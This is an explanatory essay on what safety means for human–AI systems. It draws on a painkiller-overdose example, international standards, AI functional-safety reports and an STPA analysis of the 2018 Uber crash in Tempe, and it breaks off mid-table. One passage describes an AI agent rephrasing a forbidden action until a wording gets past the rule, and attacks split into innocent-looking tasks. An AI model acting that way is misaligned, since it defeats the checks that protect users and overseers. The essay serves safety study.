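# What "safe" means for systems made of people and AI

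## Why safety belongs to the whole system and not to a single output

A human–AI system consists of people, AI components and their surroundings, which influence each other over time. A driver, a partly automated car and the road form such a system, as do a patient, a chatbot and a medicine cabinet. Engineers, standards bodies and lawmakers define safety for these systems differently, but they agree that it concerns what happens to people and other things of value. Safety is therefore a property of the whole system, because the system can do harm even when every output of its AI component looks acceptable.

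### The painkiller example

Suppose a person with flu has taken a cold-and-flu medicine every few hours since the morning. By evening the medicine has supplied 4,000 milligrams of paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States), the most an adult should take in a day. The person has a headache, finds a box of plain paracetamol tablets and asks a chatbot how many to take. The chatbot correctly gives the dose on the label, and a content filter, which screens answers for harmful material, lets the answer through. The person takes the tablets, keeps taking both products at their labelled doses for the rest of the week, and ends up in hospital with liver damage.

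This case is fictional, but its details are ordinary. *Don't Overuse Acetaminophen*, a notice from the US Food and Drug Administration, warns about taking flu medicine all day and then a couple of tablets for a headache in the evening. More than 600 medicines contain acetaminophen, and the daily limit covers all of them together. The person also had little reason to mention the flu medicine. *Exploring public knowledge and perceptions regarding per os OTC pain-relieving medications* reports a survey in which 50.3% of participants did not know that one combination product contained paracetamol (acetaminophen), and 71.5% did not know that another did.

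Whether a dose is safe also depends on what the person takes during the rest of the week. *Presentations Related to Acute Paracetamol Intoxication in an Urban Emergency Department*, a Swiss study, covers 38 accidental poisonings. In 33 of them, the patient had taken too much over many days because the pain did not go away. The median intake was 8.2 grams a day, about what a person would take by following the labels on two products that each allow 4 grams.

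Safety engineers describe such a case by starting from the outcome they want to prevent and working backwards. Thomas (2013) does this for toxic chemicals in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*. The loss is death, illness or injury from exposure, the hazard is an uncontrolled release, and the safety constraint is that such a release must not happen. The painkiller case fits the same pattern.

| Term | Meaning | In the painkiller case |
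|---|---|---|
| Human–AI system | People, AI components and their surroundings, taken together | The person, the chatbot and its filter, both medicines and their labels |
| Critical need | A human need whose violation does the person unacceptable, often irreparable damage | A working liver |
| Safety constraint | A condition that the system must keep satisfying to avoid hazards or losses | Paracetamol from all products stays within 4,000 mg in 24 hours |
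| Hazard | A source of harm or, in system safety, a state of the system that leads to a loss under unfavourable conditions | The person's intake has passed that limit |
| Risk | The combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it is | How likely people who ask this question are to overdose, and how badly an overdose injures them |
| Harm | Damage to a person, and in some definitions to property, the environment or rights | Liver damage |
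| Loss | Any outcome that those with a stake in the system consider unacceptable | Here the same as the harm |

Harm and loss are the same here, but a loss need not injure anybody. NASA's *Introduction to System Safety* (2013) counts destroyed property, a failed mission and environmental damage as losses, and one of Thomas's examples is a satellite that its operators cannot recover. A hazard also does not always lead to a loss. Whether too much paracetamol injures someone depends on conditions such as how long they keep taking too much and how much alcohol they drink; the FDA's *Acetaminophen* page warns of severe liver damage at three or more alcoholic drinks a day. Engineers concentrate on the hazard because they can address it in the design, but they cannot control how much the user drinks.

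The safety constraint in this example applies to a running total. The chatbot's answer does not include that total, and the person does not know it, so checking the answer cannot show whether the system is still within its constraint.

### Reliability and safety

Every product in the painkiller example was reliable, in the sense that it did what its specification says. The medicines contained what their labels listed, the chatbot gave the right number, and the filter had no false or forbidden statement to stop. Safety, by contrast, means that the system as a whole does not lead to a loss.

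Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who has worked on software and safety for some forty years, argues in a column for Communications of the ACM that people in her field often treat reliability as a stand-in for safety. She writes that engineers can trace a danger in the whole system to the behaviour of its parts, but they cannot conclude that the whole is safe because each part is safe when examined alone.

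In her slides, Leveson uses the battery fires on the Boeing 787 as an example of a reliable system that was unsafe. Various electronics shut down, including the ventilation, so nobody could redirect the smoke out of the cabin. The software had met all its requirements, but the requirements were unsafe.

Diemert and Weber (2022) remark in *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* that the safest parcel-delivery robot is one that never leaves the garage. It runs into no one, but it also delivers nothing. A chatbot that refuses all questions about medicines looks similarly safe but may not be, because a person who gets no answer may guess, and the guess may be worse than what the label says.

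One could object that a part did fail, because the person should have read both boxes. Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents*, call this the person approach to error, which blames an individual and responds with education or discipline. They favour a system approach, which assumes that mistakes will happen and changes the conditions around whoever makes them. This approach is already used to manage human error, and they want to extend it to AI agents. The FDA has used both approaches. It tells people to read every label, and it has also limited how much of the drug a prescription medicine may contain, which gives some protection even to people who read nothing.

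### How output-based safety works

Most safety work on chatbots concerns their outputs. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, survey the main techniques and find that training on human feedback dominates. In its best-known form, people compare two answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and further training shifts the chatbot towards answers that the second model scores highly. A newer variant skips the second model and trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons. A chatbot can also learn to refuse this way, if people consistently prefer "I can't help with that" to instructions for a bomb.

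Two further techniques catch what training misses. Harmfulness classifiers are separate models that label a prompt or an answer as harmful so the developer can block it. In red-teaming, human or automated testers try to provoke bad outputs. Developers use the results to train better classifiers or to retrain the chatbot to give different answers.

Output tests can establish how often a model produces a certain kind of output over a certain set of prompts, and whether a change in training has made that output rarer. For some dangers, that is much of what we need to know. Working instructions for a biological weapon are dangerous whoever asks for them. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) is otherwise critical of output tests, but it calls evaluations of such abilities an essential foundation. Bellay and colleagues grant that preference training has succeeded at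 specific objectives, but they find that it has a mixed record as a general assurance of safety, and that some unwanted behaviours get worse with more of it.

According to Leveson's column, testing can show whether software meets its requirements, but not whether the requirements are right. If the requirement is that a dosing answer must match the label, the painkiller answer will pass however many times the developer repeats the test.

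### What an output test leaves out

The most obvious thing that judging a single output leaves out is the user's situation. Kempermann and colleagues put health and finance questions to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another language model then rated the safety of each answer on a seven-point scale, once without information about the user and once with a user profile written by people with professional experience in the field. For users in the most vulnerable group, adding the profile lowered the rating of the same answers from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe").

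The researchers tested whether it would help if users mentioned relevant facts about themselves, by adding one, three or five such facts to the question. For the most vulnerable users, the rating rose from 3 to almost 4, but a gap of about one point remained. Choosing the facts that professionals thought most relevant made no significant difference compared with choosing those that users said they would be most likely to share. The study is small and exploratory, and no experts checked the model's ratings, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

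*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) applied the same rating scheme to real conversations. Users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan donated their ChatGPT histories, which contained 15,555 conversations about health. In 5,657 of these, the user had already revealed something lasting about their health or circumstances in an earlier conversation. About one in four of this group that looked low-risk in isolation were rated high-risk once the rating model was given the user's earlier disclosures. Fitness advice changed most. It had been among the safest-looking topics, but its high-risk share rose by 26 to 30 percentage points. Advice to lift heavy weights, for example, can be dangerous for someone who has just had surgery.

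The raters were again language models using the scheme from Kempermann and colleagues, so the two studies are less independent than they look. The scores estimate risk and don't measure what happened to anyone's health. A rater given a list of illnesses may also be more likely to find danger. Still, in the high-risk cases that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella examined, the user had usually already disclosed the decisive fact, in the same conversation or an earlier one. This part of the problem seems fixable, since a developer can give the safety check more of the user's history.

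More history does not show what the user will do afterwards. After reading the same sentence from the chatbot about the dose, one person takes two tablets and goes to bed, another repeats the dose for a week, and a third looks at the flu medicine again and stops. Bajcsy and Fisac's main objection to judging outputs alone is that an output's consequences depend on how people respond to it over time, so nobody can determine them just by examining the output. A rating model can at best estimate how people will respond.

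Some effects also build up over many turns, even when no single turn is at fault. If the person with flu asks about the dose again on each of five days, the chatbot can answer correctly every time while the problem gets worse. Bellay and colleagues describe how someone can do this deliberately, by splitting a cyber-attack into tasks that each look innocent. It can also happen by accident, when an AI agent rejects a forbidden action, rephrases it several times while planning, and eventually accepts a wording that gets around the rule. Even careful measurement can miss these effects. In their basic scoring, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella rate each message in the light of the last five exchanges and give the whole conversation the score of its worst message. This would detect a slow drift over forty exchanges only if one message looked bad by itself or compared with the few before it.

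### Why outputs still need judging

Developers still need output tests, because they can observe an output, test it before release and change it, which they can't do with the contents of a stranger's medicine cabinet. Testing against every kind of user is also hard, and Kempermann and colleagues concede that covering the vast number of combinations of users and situations may be intractable. Checks that draw on a user's history require the company to read and keep more private information, which Roy Chowdhury and Garimella warn could turn into surveillance.

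Their data give another reason to look at outputs. Of the conversations that seemed high-risk in isolation, only 5.6 to 9.9%, depending on the country, were low-risk once the user's history was known. A bad mark on an output test is therefore fairly reliable, at least by this rating scheme, and more reliable than a good one. Many of the faults were also plain in the text. Of 128 high-risk conversations that one of the researchers read, 61 contained incorrect or harmful advice, and 56 failed to send the user to a professional or to urgent care.

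A developer can also act on a system-wide constraint by changing individual outputs. The chatbot in the painkiller example could have asked what else the person had taken that day, or added that many flu medicines contain the same drug. Either would have been a small change to one answer, but a developer would know to make it only after thinking about the running total. Developers can then write tests. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (2026) presents DoseBench, a benchmark of how language models handle questions about doses of over-the-counter medicines.

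The criteria such a test should use depend on how safety is defined, and the definitions fall into three groups. International standards define safety as freedom from intolerable risk, which allows some risk that society accepts. System safety engineers define it through constraints that the whole system must enforce, such as the daily limit on paracetamol from all products combined. Bajcsy and Fisac define it as continuing to meet a person's critical needs.

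## The definition in international standards: freedom from intolerable risk

ISO/IEC Guide 51 is a handbook for people who write technical standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish it so that committees working on machinery, chemicals, medicine or consumer products use the same vocabulary. It defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk, so something can count as safe and still cause some harm.

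### From "unacceptable" to "not tolerable"

The first edition of the guide, ISO/IEC's *Guidelines for the inclusion of safety aspects in standards* (1990), defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm", wording taken from a 1986 general glossary. ISO and IEC revised the guide in 1999, and the third edition, *Safety aspects* (2014), defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". The two definitions mean nearly the same thing, because a note in the newer edition treats "acceptable" and "tolerable" as synonyms, and the words "of harm" were redundant when both editions define risk by the likelihood and severity of harm.

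ISO/IEC Guide 51 (1990) states that there can be no absolute safety, and it distinguishes evaluating risk from judging safety. Evaluating a risk is a scientific activity that estimates how probable and how severe the harm is. Judging safety means deciding whether that risk is acceptable, which depends on the society concerned. For example, tests can show that a heater burns one user in a million each year, but not whether that risk is low enough to call the heater safe.

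In the 2014 edition, ISO/IEC list several considerations for that second decision: the current values of society, the best balance between absolute safety and what is achievable, the demands on the product, and its cost-effectiveness. They add that the tolerable level needs review when new technology makes further improvement affordable. A risk can therefore become intolerable even if the product stays the same. ISO/IEC give no number for tolerable risk and do not specify who speaks for society. In practice, either the committee that drafts a product standard or the manufacturer who applies a more general one makes the decision. Electropedia, IEC's online vocabulary, leaves intolerable risk to be defined case by case in a note to *safety* (2023), an entry on electrical energy storage systems.

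### Harm, hazard and misuse

The 2014 edition defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. The 1990 edition used "physical injury" and left out the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation is one in which people, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard. In the painkiller case, the hazard is the paracetamol itself, and the hazardous situation begins when the person starts taking two products that contain it. System safety engineers would instead use "hazard" for the moment when the total dose passes the daily limit.

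Two further terms describe how people use a product. Intended use is use in line with the information supplied with the product or, if there is none, with generally understood patterns of usage. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour", including the behaviour of children, older people and people with disabilities. A general-purpose chatbot comes with few instructions, so its intended use depends largely on what people commonly do with it, and many people ask about their health. Asking about a dose without mentioning the flu medicine is at least reasonably foreseeable misuse, so under the Guide, a standard for such a product would have to cover it.

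In 1990, ISO/IEC's definition of foreseeable misuse included a clause that the newer definition lacks, which said that the product's design, together with common human behaviour, may induce the misuse. This clause fits chatbots rather well, since a fluent and confident answer can discourage someone from checking the box.

### Advice on the word "safe"

ISO/IEC Guide 51 discourages using "safe" and "safety" as adjectives, because people tend to read them as a promise that nothing can go wrong and because the words often add no information. Its suggested replacements include "protective helmet" for "safety helmet" and "slip resistant floor-covering" for "safe floor-covering". By the same logic, a company would replace "safe health chatbot" with a description such as "health chatbot that asks about other medicines before it gives a dose".

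The same clause describes "safe" as the state of being protected from recognised hazards that are likely to cause harm. This is looser than defining safety as freedom from intolerable risk, because a product may protect people from every recognised hazard and still carry an intolerable risk that nobody has noticed. The difference hardly matters for a bread knife, whose dangers have long been known, but it matters more for a technology that people only recently began to consult about medicines.

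### The American military standard

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012) defines safety with no allowance for risk, as "freedom from conditions that can cause" death, injury, occupational illness, damage to equipment or property, or damage to the environment. Taken literally, this definition would make every aircraft unsafe. But the standard separately defines *system safety* as engineering and management work to achieve acceptable risk within the limits of effectiveness, time and cost. So its practical goal is close to that of Guide 51, and the absolute wording describes an ideal.

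The two documents differ more on who decides. Guide 51 bases tolerable risk on the values of society. In the Department of Defense standard, acceptable risk is whatever risk a designated official will accept without further measures. Engineers inform that decision by placing each hazard in a grid of severity and probability. A mishap that could kill someone is a "high" risk if it will probably occur several times in the life of one item, and a "medium" risk if it is so improbable that engineers can assume it may never occur. A representative of the users has to agree formally before the official accepts a "serious" or "high" risk. The grid also has a row for hazards that no longer exist, but engineers may not use training, warnings or protective equipment to justify moving a hazard there.

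### The loop of assessment and reduction

Guide 51 contains a procedure for reaching tolerable risk. The following steps apply it to an imaginary app that answers questions about over-the-counter medicines.

1. The developer identifies the likely users, including vulnerable ones, and anyone else whom the product affects. For the app, this includes people with liver disease and children whose parents ask on their behalf.
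2. The developer identifies the intended use and the foreseeable misuse. Someone will ask about one medicine while taking another.
3. The developer looks for hazards in every stage of the product's life, from installation to disposal. Maintenance is one of these stages, so an update that changes the app's answers belongs here.
4. The developer estimates the risk to each group of users and judges whether it is tolerable. A comparison with a similar product can help, in this case perhaps the printed leaflet.
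5. If the risk is not tolerable, the developer reduces it and assesses it again, until it is.

For the last step, ISO/IEC prescribe an order of priority. Inherently safe design, such as a tablet that contains less of the drug, comes first because protection that is part of the product is likely to keep working. Guards and protective devices come second because they can fail and people can get around them. For example, the app could keep a running total of paracetamol and refuse to recommend a dose that would take the total over the limit. Information for users, such as a disclaimer below a chatbot's answer, comes last because people may not follow it, and it must not replace the other two measures.

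The drafters also warn that a measure against one risk can create another that is intolerable. For example, a blanket refusal to answer questions about painkillers could do this.

### Integrity levels

The standard IEC 61508 covers the second kind of measure, protective devices. It deals with functional safety, the part of safety that depends on protective equipment and software working correctly. Engineers who apply it must work out how dependable each protective function needs to be.

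Take a pressure vessel in a chemical plant. Without protection, the pressure would reach a dangerous level 0.05 times a year, or once in 20 years. The tolerable frequency is 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years. A protective function, made up of a sensor, a controller and a relief valve, has to close the gap:

0.05 ÷ 0.0001 = 500

The function must make the event 500 times rarer, so it may fail on at most 1 in 500 of the occasions when the pressure rises and the valve has to open, a failure probability of 0.002. IEC 61508 groups such probabilities into four safety integrity levels, and 0.002 falls in level 2.

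| Safety integrity level | Probability of failing when needed | Factor by which it reduces risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

These figures apply to functions that rarely have to act. For functions in frequent or continuous use, engineers count dangerous failures per hour instead. In both cases, the level applies to one protective function, not the whole plant.

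### Where people enter the calculation

People affect every number in the calculation. According to the software company Spyrosoft's summary of an annex of the standard, the tolerable frequency depends on how severe the possible injuries are, how many people are exposed, and how often and how long they are exposed. People misuse equipment, which makes the dangerous event more frequent. They can also be a protective layer, for instance when an operator hears an alarm and shuts off the inflow. The next table changes one of these factors at a time in the pressure vessel example.

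| Situation | Events per year that the function has to deal with | Tolerable events per year | Required factor | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 500 | 2 |
| Many more people work nearby, so the tolerable frequency is ten times lower | 0.05 | 0.00001 | 5,000 | 3 |
| Staff regularly overfill the vessel to save time | 0.5 | 0.0001 | 5,000 | 3 |
| An operator prevents nine out of ten events | 0.005 | 0.0001 | 50 | 1 |

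The last row is attractive to a plant owner because a level 1 function is cheaper than a level 2 function, but it relies on an assumption about how many events the operator catches. If the operator catches only half of them on a busy night shift, the function has to handle 0.025 events a year. It fails on 1 in 50 of those, so 0.0005 a year get through, which is five times the tolerable frequency, even though the sensor, controller and valve all meet their specification.

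Systems with AI often rely on a similar assumption, that a person will notice the AI's mistakes. The engineer then needs a figure for how often that person will succeed, which is much harder to get than the failure rate of a valve. The draft of the next edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), reasonably requires that any safety strategy consider the influence of humans on functional safety, but it doesn't provide that figure.

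### What an AI component changes

The calculation works best for random failures. For example, valves sometimes stick, and an engineer with records of thousands of valves can estimate how often. If one valve isn't dependable enough, adding a second helps, because the two will rarely stick at the same time.

Software doesn't wear out. Its failures are systematic, meaning they follow from a definite cause, such as a design error, and occur whenever that cause is present. Two copies of the same program will make the same mistake on the same input. Engineers therefore try to prevent systematic failures by writing down exactly what the software has to do and checking every stage of the work against that specification. According to the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), there is a robust body of knowledge on preventing such failures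 in conventional software.

Machine learning undermines the method because the developer supplies examples instead of a complete specification. For example, a camera system might stop a press when it detects a hand. Nobody can specify in pixels what a hand looks like from every angle, in every light, or partly hidden by a sleeve, so the developer trains the system on thousands of pictures and hopes they cover the important cases. If no picture shows a gloved hand, the system may miss gloved hands every time.

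That failure is systematic, but its frequency depends on what the workers wear. In July, one hand in a thousand may be in a glove, and the system easily meets a target of 1 failure in 500. In January, one hand in ten may be gloved, and the system fails fifty times as often as the target allows, although nothing in it has changed. About 1,500 trials without a failure would give 95% confidence that the system fails less than once in 500 times, but only if the trials resemble the situations it will meet later, and trials in July don't resemble January. ISO/IEC also say that the behaviour of systems that keep learning in use gradually moves away from what the engineers tested. For road vehicles, a separate standard already covers dangers caused by limited performance.

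### How TR 5469 sorts AI

When ISO and IEC published TR 5469 in January 2024, existing functional safety standards did not cover AI, and some of them explicitly prohibited it. The report, which contains no binding requirements, offers a way to classify AI by two criteria, the first of which is how engineers use it.

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | It is part of the safety system and can make decisions automatically |
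| A2 | It is part of the safety system but can't make such decisions; it may, for example, run diagnostics |
| B1 | Engineers use it only during development, and the function they develop with it can make automatic decisions |
| B2 | Engineers use it only during development, and the function can't make automatic decisions |
| C | It is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often the function has to act |
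| D | It is outside the safety function, and sufficient separation keeps it from having any effect |

The camera at the press is level A1. An AI program that schedules the press's work might be level C, because a faster schedule brings workers' hands near the machine more often.

The other line concerns the technology. Class I is AI that engineers can develop and review with existing functional safety standards. With class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can still name the properties that the AI needs and methods of achieving them. With class III, they can't name such properties and methods. The class depends on what engineers know how to demonstrate, so a technology may move to a better class as methods improve.

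The report covers AI only in protective functions, the second of the three kinds of risk reduction. It provides no methodology for AI in the other two, inherently safe design and information for users. A chatbot that warns someone not to combine two medicines gives information to a user, so the report's methods don't cover it. The report also bases tolerable risk on the "current state of the art", whereas Guide 51 refers to the current values of society. Engineers can largely settle the state of the art among themselves, but not society's values.

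### The next generation of standards

ISO and IEC are replacing the report with a three-part series of the same title, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TS 22440). Part 1 will contain requirements, part 2 guidance and part 3 examples. The comment period for the committee draft of part 3 ended on 11 April 2026. A joint group of AI and functional safety specialists is writing the series, according to the proposal for part 2, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*. The German standards body DIN describes part 1 in its entry, *Artificial intelligence*, as a companion to the existing functional safety standards, so engineers will still need IEC 61508.

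Voting on the third edition of IEC 61508 closes on 13 November 2026, according to the IEC, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The new edition clarifies how the standard applies to AI, human factors and security, but its requirements on these topics cover only hazard and risk analysis, and it refers to outside guidance for the rest. In draft wording published by the British standards body BSI, the standard applies to class I software on its own, but engineers using class II software would also have to meet the additional requirements in TS 22440.

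### Is AI a reliability problem?

Some safety engineers think this effort to make AI dependable enough for protective functions is often unnecessary. Winther and Fredriksen (2025) argue in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* that developers should first try to design a system whose safety doesn't depend on the AI. If they succeed, a mistake by the AI is a reliability problem. The system stops or brakes when it doesn't need to, but nobody gets hurt.

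Their example is a simplified car. Adaptive cruise control and blind-spot warnings can use AI because a separate collision-avoidance function handles the danger if they fail. That function can use radar or laser sensors and simple rules. To keep the car in its lane, another safety function, they propose a cable under the road that sensors on the car can detect. Conventional technology thus performs the safety functions, and the AI makes the drive smoother.

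They also describe how to add AI to a plant that already has ordinary control software and an independent safety function. A monitor checks the state of the plant in every control cycle and selects whether the AI or the ordinary software controls the next one. If the AI moves the plant towards a dangerous state, the ordinary software takes over before the safety function has to act. Engineers then need to show that neither the AI nor the monitor can interfere with the safety function, rather than prove that the AI is safe.

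Without an independent safety function, engineers have more to prove. They have to show that the monitor will hand over control before the plant becomes unsafe, that the old software can then keep it safe, and that neither the monitor nor the AI can make the old software fail. Whether this is possible depends mainly on how fast the plant can change. A storage tank that fills over several hours leaves time to intervene, but a vehicle at motorway speed may not.

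I would separate reliability from safety less sharply than this, because the calculation for the pressure vessel connects them.

The safety function there fails 1 in every 500 times it is needed. If an AI controller drove the pressure to its limit every two years instead of every twenty, the same function would let through ten times as many dangerous events. Level C in TR 5469 covers such indirect effects. Winther and Fredriksen's monitor partly addresses the problem by keeping the AI from triggering the safety function too often, but the engineers then have to know how well the monitor works.

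The approach also needs a conventional safety function that is good enough. Winther and Fredriksen concede that AI is sometimes the only realistic option. They give the example of autonomous driving, where laying a cable under every road is hardly practical and simple rules may not be able to tell a pedestrian from a plastic bag.

Alexander (2026), a senior lecturer at the University of York, is more worried about such cases in *Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens*, though he doesn't discuss Winther and Fredriksen's paper. He writes about generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. If someone used it to control medical treatment or to turn spoken instructions into the movements of a car, safe behaviour would depend on a technology that has "almost none of the guarantees" that safety-critical software has come to rely on. He wants laboratory research, industry-wide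 standards and specialised methods of analysis before anyone does this.

Winther and Fredriksen share Alexander's doubt that anyone can provide strong assurance for the most capable AI, so they want to keep safety independent of it. Alexander recommends building a wider system around a generative tool to compensate for its errors. His objection is strongest where no independent function can catch the error. For example, a fixed upper limit on an infusion pump's dose will hold whatever the AI recommends, but no simple limit can detect that the AI has chosen the wrong drug for a particular patient.

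Alexander is also cautious about safety engineers using generative AI, for example to list hazards. The list matters less than what the engineers learn about their system while compiling it, and the finished list doesn't show how much they learned.

Winther and Fredriksen leave the interaction between people and AI out of their paper, and the painkiller case shows why it is difficult to include. Software without AI could enforce the daily limit on paracetamol. But the dosing app depends on what the person with flu tells it, whereas a monitor in a plant reads the pressure from a sensor.

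## The 2018 test-car death in Tempe: safety as enforced constraints

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car running Uber's automated driving software hit and killed a 49-year-old woman, Elaine Herzberg (KPBS, 2019), in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated the crash and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The sensors had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact, and the system recorded no sensor failure. The Volvo also came with an automatic emergency brake, the kind of independent safety function that Winther and Fredriksen recommend, but it was off whenever Uber's software was driving.

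Nancy Leveson's account of safety fits this accident well. She explains accidents as a system's failure to enforce safety constraints, which can happen even when no part breaks.

### The last six seconds

Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the northbound lanes of N. Mill Avenue, away from any crosswalk. It was dark, but street lights lit the road. The car approached in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph, just under the speed limit, as she crossed from its left.

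| Seconds before impact | Software's label for Herzberg | What the software predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object in turn | Stationary and driving along the next lane in turn |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
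| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; too late to steer around; emergency |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds; the software plans a gentle slowdown |

The labels mattered because the software predicted an object's movement partly from its earlier positions, and it discarded those positions whenever the label changed. Each new label made the software treat Herzberg as a new object. One position doesn't show which way an object is moving, so the software usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted a little longer, it predicted that she would move along the next lane, as vehicles and bicycles normally do, rather than cross in front of the car.

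The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, Uber had not programmed it to expect people to cross outside crosswalks. It might have predicted such a crossing from a person's measured speed, but only while it continued to classify that person as a pedestrian.

### Why the car did not brake

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software registered an emergency, meaning that only very hard or very sudden braking could prevent a collision. It then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had built in this pause because the software sometimes detected hazards that did not exist, which could have triggered extreme manoeuvres. During the pause, the software checked the hazard, and the operator was supposed to take over if it was real, but no alarm warned her.

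A rough calculation from the recorded speeds shows what the pause cost. When it began, the car was doing 43.2 mph (19.3 metres per second) and was about 22.3 metres from the point of impact. The deceleration needed to stop in that distance is the speed squared, divided by twice the distance:

19.3² ÷ (2 × 22.3) ≈ 8.4 m/s²

Uber's software could not brake harder than 7 m/s², but police tests found that the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road. After the one-second pause, only 3.6 metres remained, and stopping would have required braking at about 45 m/s², which no ordinary car can do. Brakes take a moment to work, so the car might still have hit Herzberg without the pause, though probably more slowly.

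After the pause, Uber's design allowed hard braking only if it would prevent the collision, not if it would just soften the impact. The car hit her at 39 mph.

The Volvo's own emergency braking system might have done better. When Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, the system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But when Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, drove the same model at a dummy pushing a bicycle, the car either stopped in time or slowed down considerably.

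Uber disabled this system because Uber's own radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between commands from two systems. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequencies and worked out such a rule with Volvo.

### The operator and the company

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone, which lay low in the centre console. She looked down 6 seconds before impact, looked up about 1 second before, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time.

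The operator spent 34% of her driving time looking down, once for 26.5 seconds on the stretch of road where the crash happened. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber had rewarded her for her overall performance a few months earlier.

Uber banned phones at the wheel and had a camera pointed at the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. When they did, it was usually after a report of an infraction. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule. In autumn 2017, Uber stopped putting a second operator in each car, which allowed it to run more cars. Other developers, such as Cruise, used two, according to Fortune (2019). Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager.

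The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed three contributing factors at Uber: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed two contributing factors outside Uber: insufficient oversight of testing by Arizona's Department of Transportation, and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while under the influence of drugs.

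### Safety as a matter of control

Leveson's account begins with the constraints. In Tempe, an obvious one is that the car must not get so close to a person in its path that it can no longer stop or steer away. No single part can guarantee this, because it depends on the sensors, the software, the brakes, the operator, the people who supervise her and the people who decide which functions are switched on. In this sense safety emerges from the whole system, and an accident means the system did not enforce its constraints well enough.

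*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a loss of control. A controller is a person, organisation or program that issues commands to keep something within limits. The thing it commands is the controlled process, and feedback is the information it receives about that process. The controller uses feedback to maintain a process model, which is its picture of the process's current state and how the process will respond to a command.

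In the Tempe car, the software was a controller and the moving car was its controlled process. Radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, supplied feedback. The software's list of surrounding objects and their predicted paths was part of its process model. From 5.6 seconds before the impact, the sensors detected something at Herzberg's position. But the process model represented her as a series of objects that stood still or moved along the next lane, instead of as one person walking steadily towards the car's lane.

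The operator was also a controller, since she could override the software at any time. Her process model seems to have been that the car would drive safely without her intervening. It usually did, so her experience gave her little reason to revise that model.

### The four steps of STPA

Engineers can use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to look for such problems before an accident. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) summarises STPA's four steps from a handbook by Leveson and Thomas. The following example applies them to the Tempe car, using the NTSB's facts and relying heavily on hindsight.

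An analyst begins by listing losses and hazards. The main loss here is the death or injury of anyone in or near the car. Uber might have added the loss of its permission to test, which Arizona's governor suspended eight days after the crash. Whoever lists the losses decides what the analysis protects, so it matters whether the people at risk have a say. The hazard is that the car is too close to a person in its path to stop or steer away. Reversing the hazard gives the safety constraint that the car must never get that close.

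The second step is a model of the control structure, which shows who or what controls what, and with which feedback.

| Controller | What it controls | How | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of Arizona | Uber's road tests | Executive orders | Uber did not have to submit a safety plan |
| Uber's management | Operators and the design of the software | Training, phone ban, staffing, choice of active functions | Cabin video, rarely reviewed; operators' notes on unusual events |
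| Operator | Software and car | Steering, braking, switching the software off | View of the road, tablet, alarms |
| Software | Car | Steering, accelerating, braking | Lidar, radar, cameras |
| Volvo's emergency brake | Car | Warning and braking | Its own radar and camera; off while the software drove |

The analyst then asks how each command in this structure could become an unsafe control action, one that leads to a hazard in some context. The controller may fail to give the command, give it when it causes a hazard, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or apply it for too long or too short a time. The Tempe case has examples of all four.

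| Possibility | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
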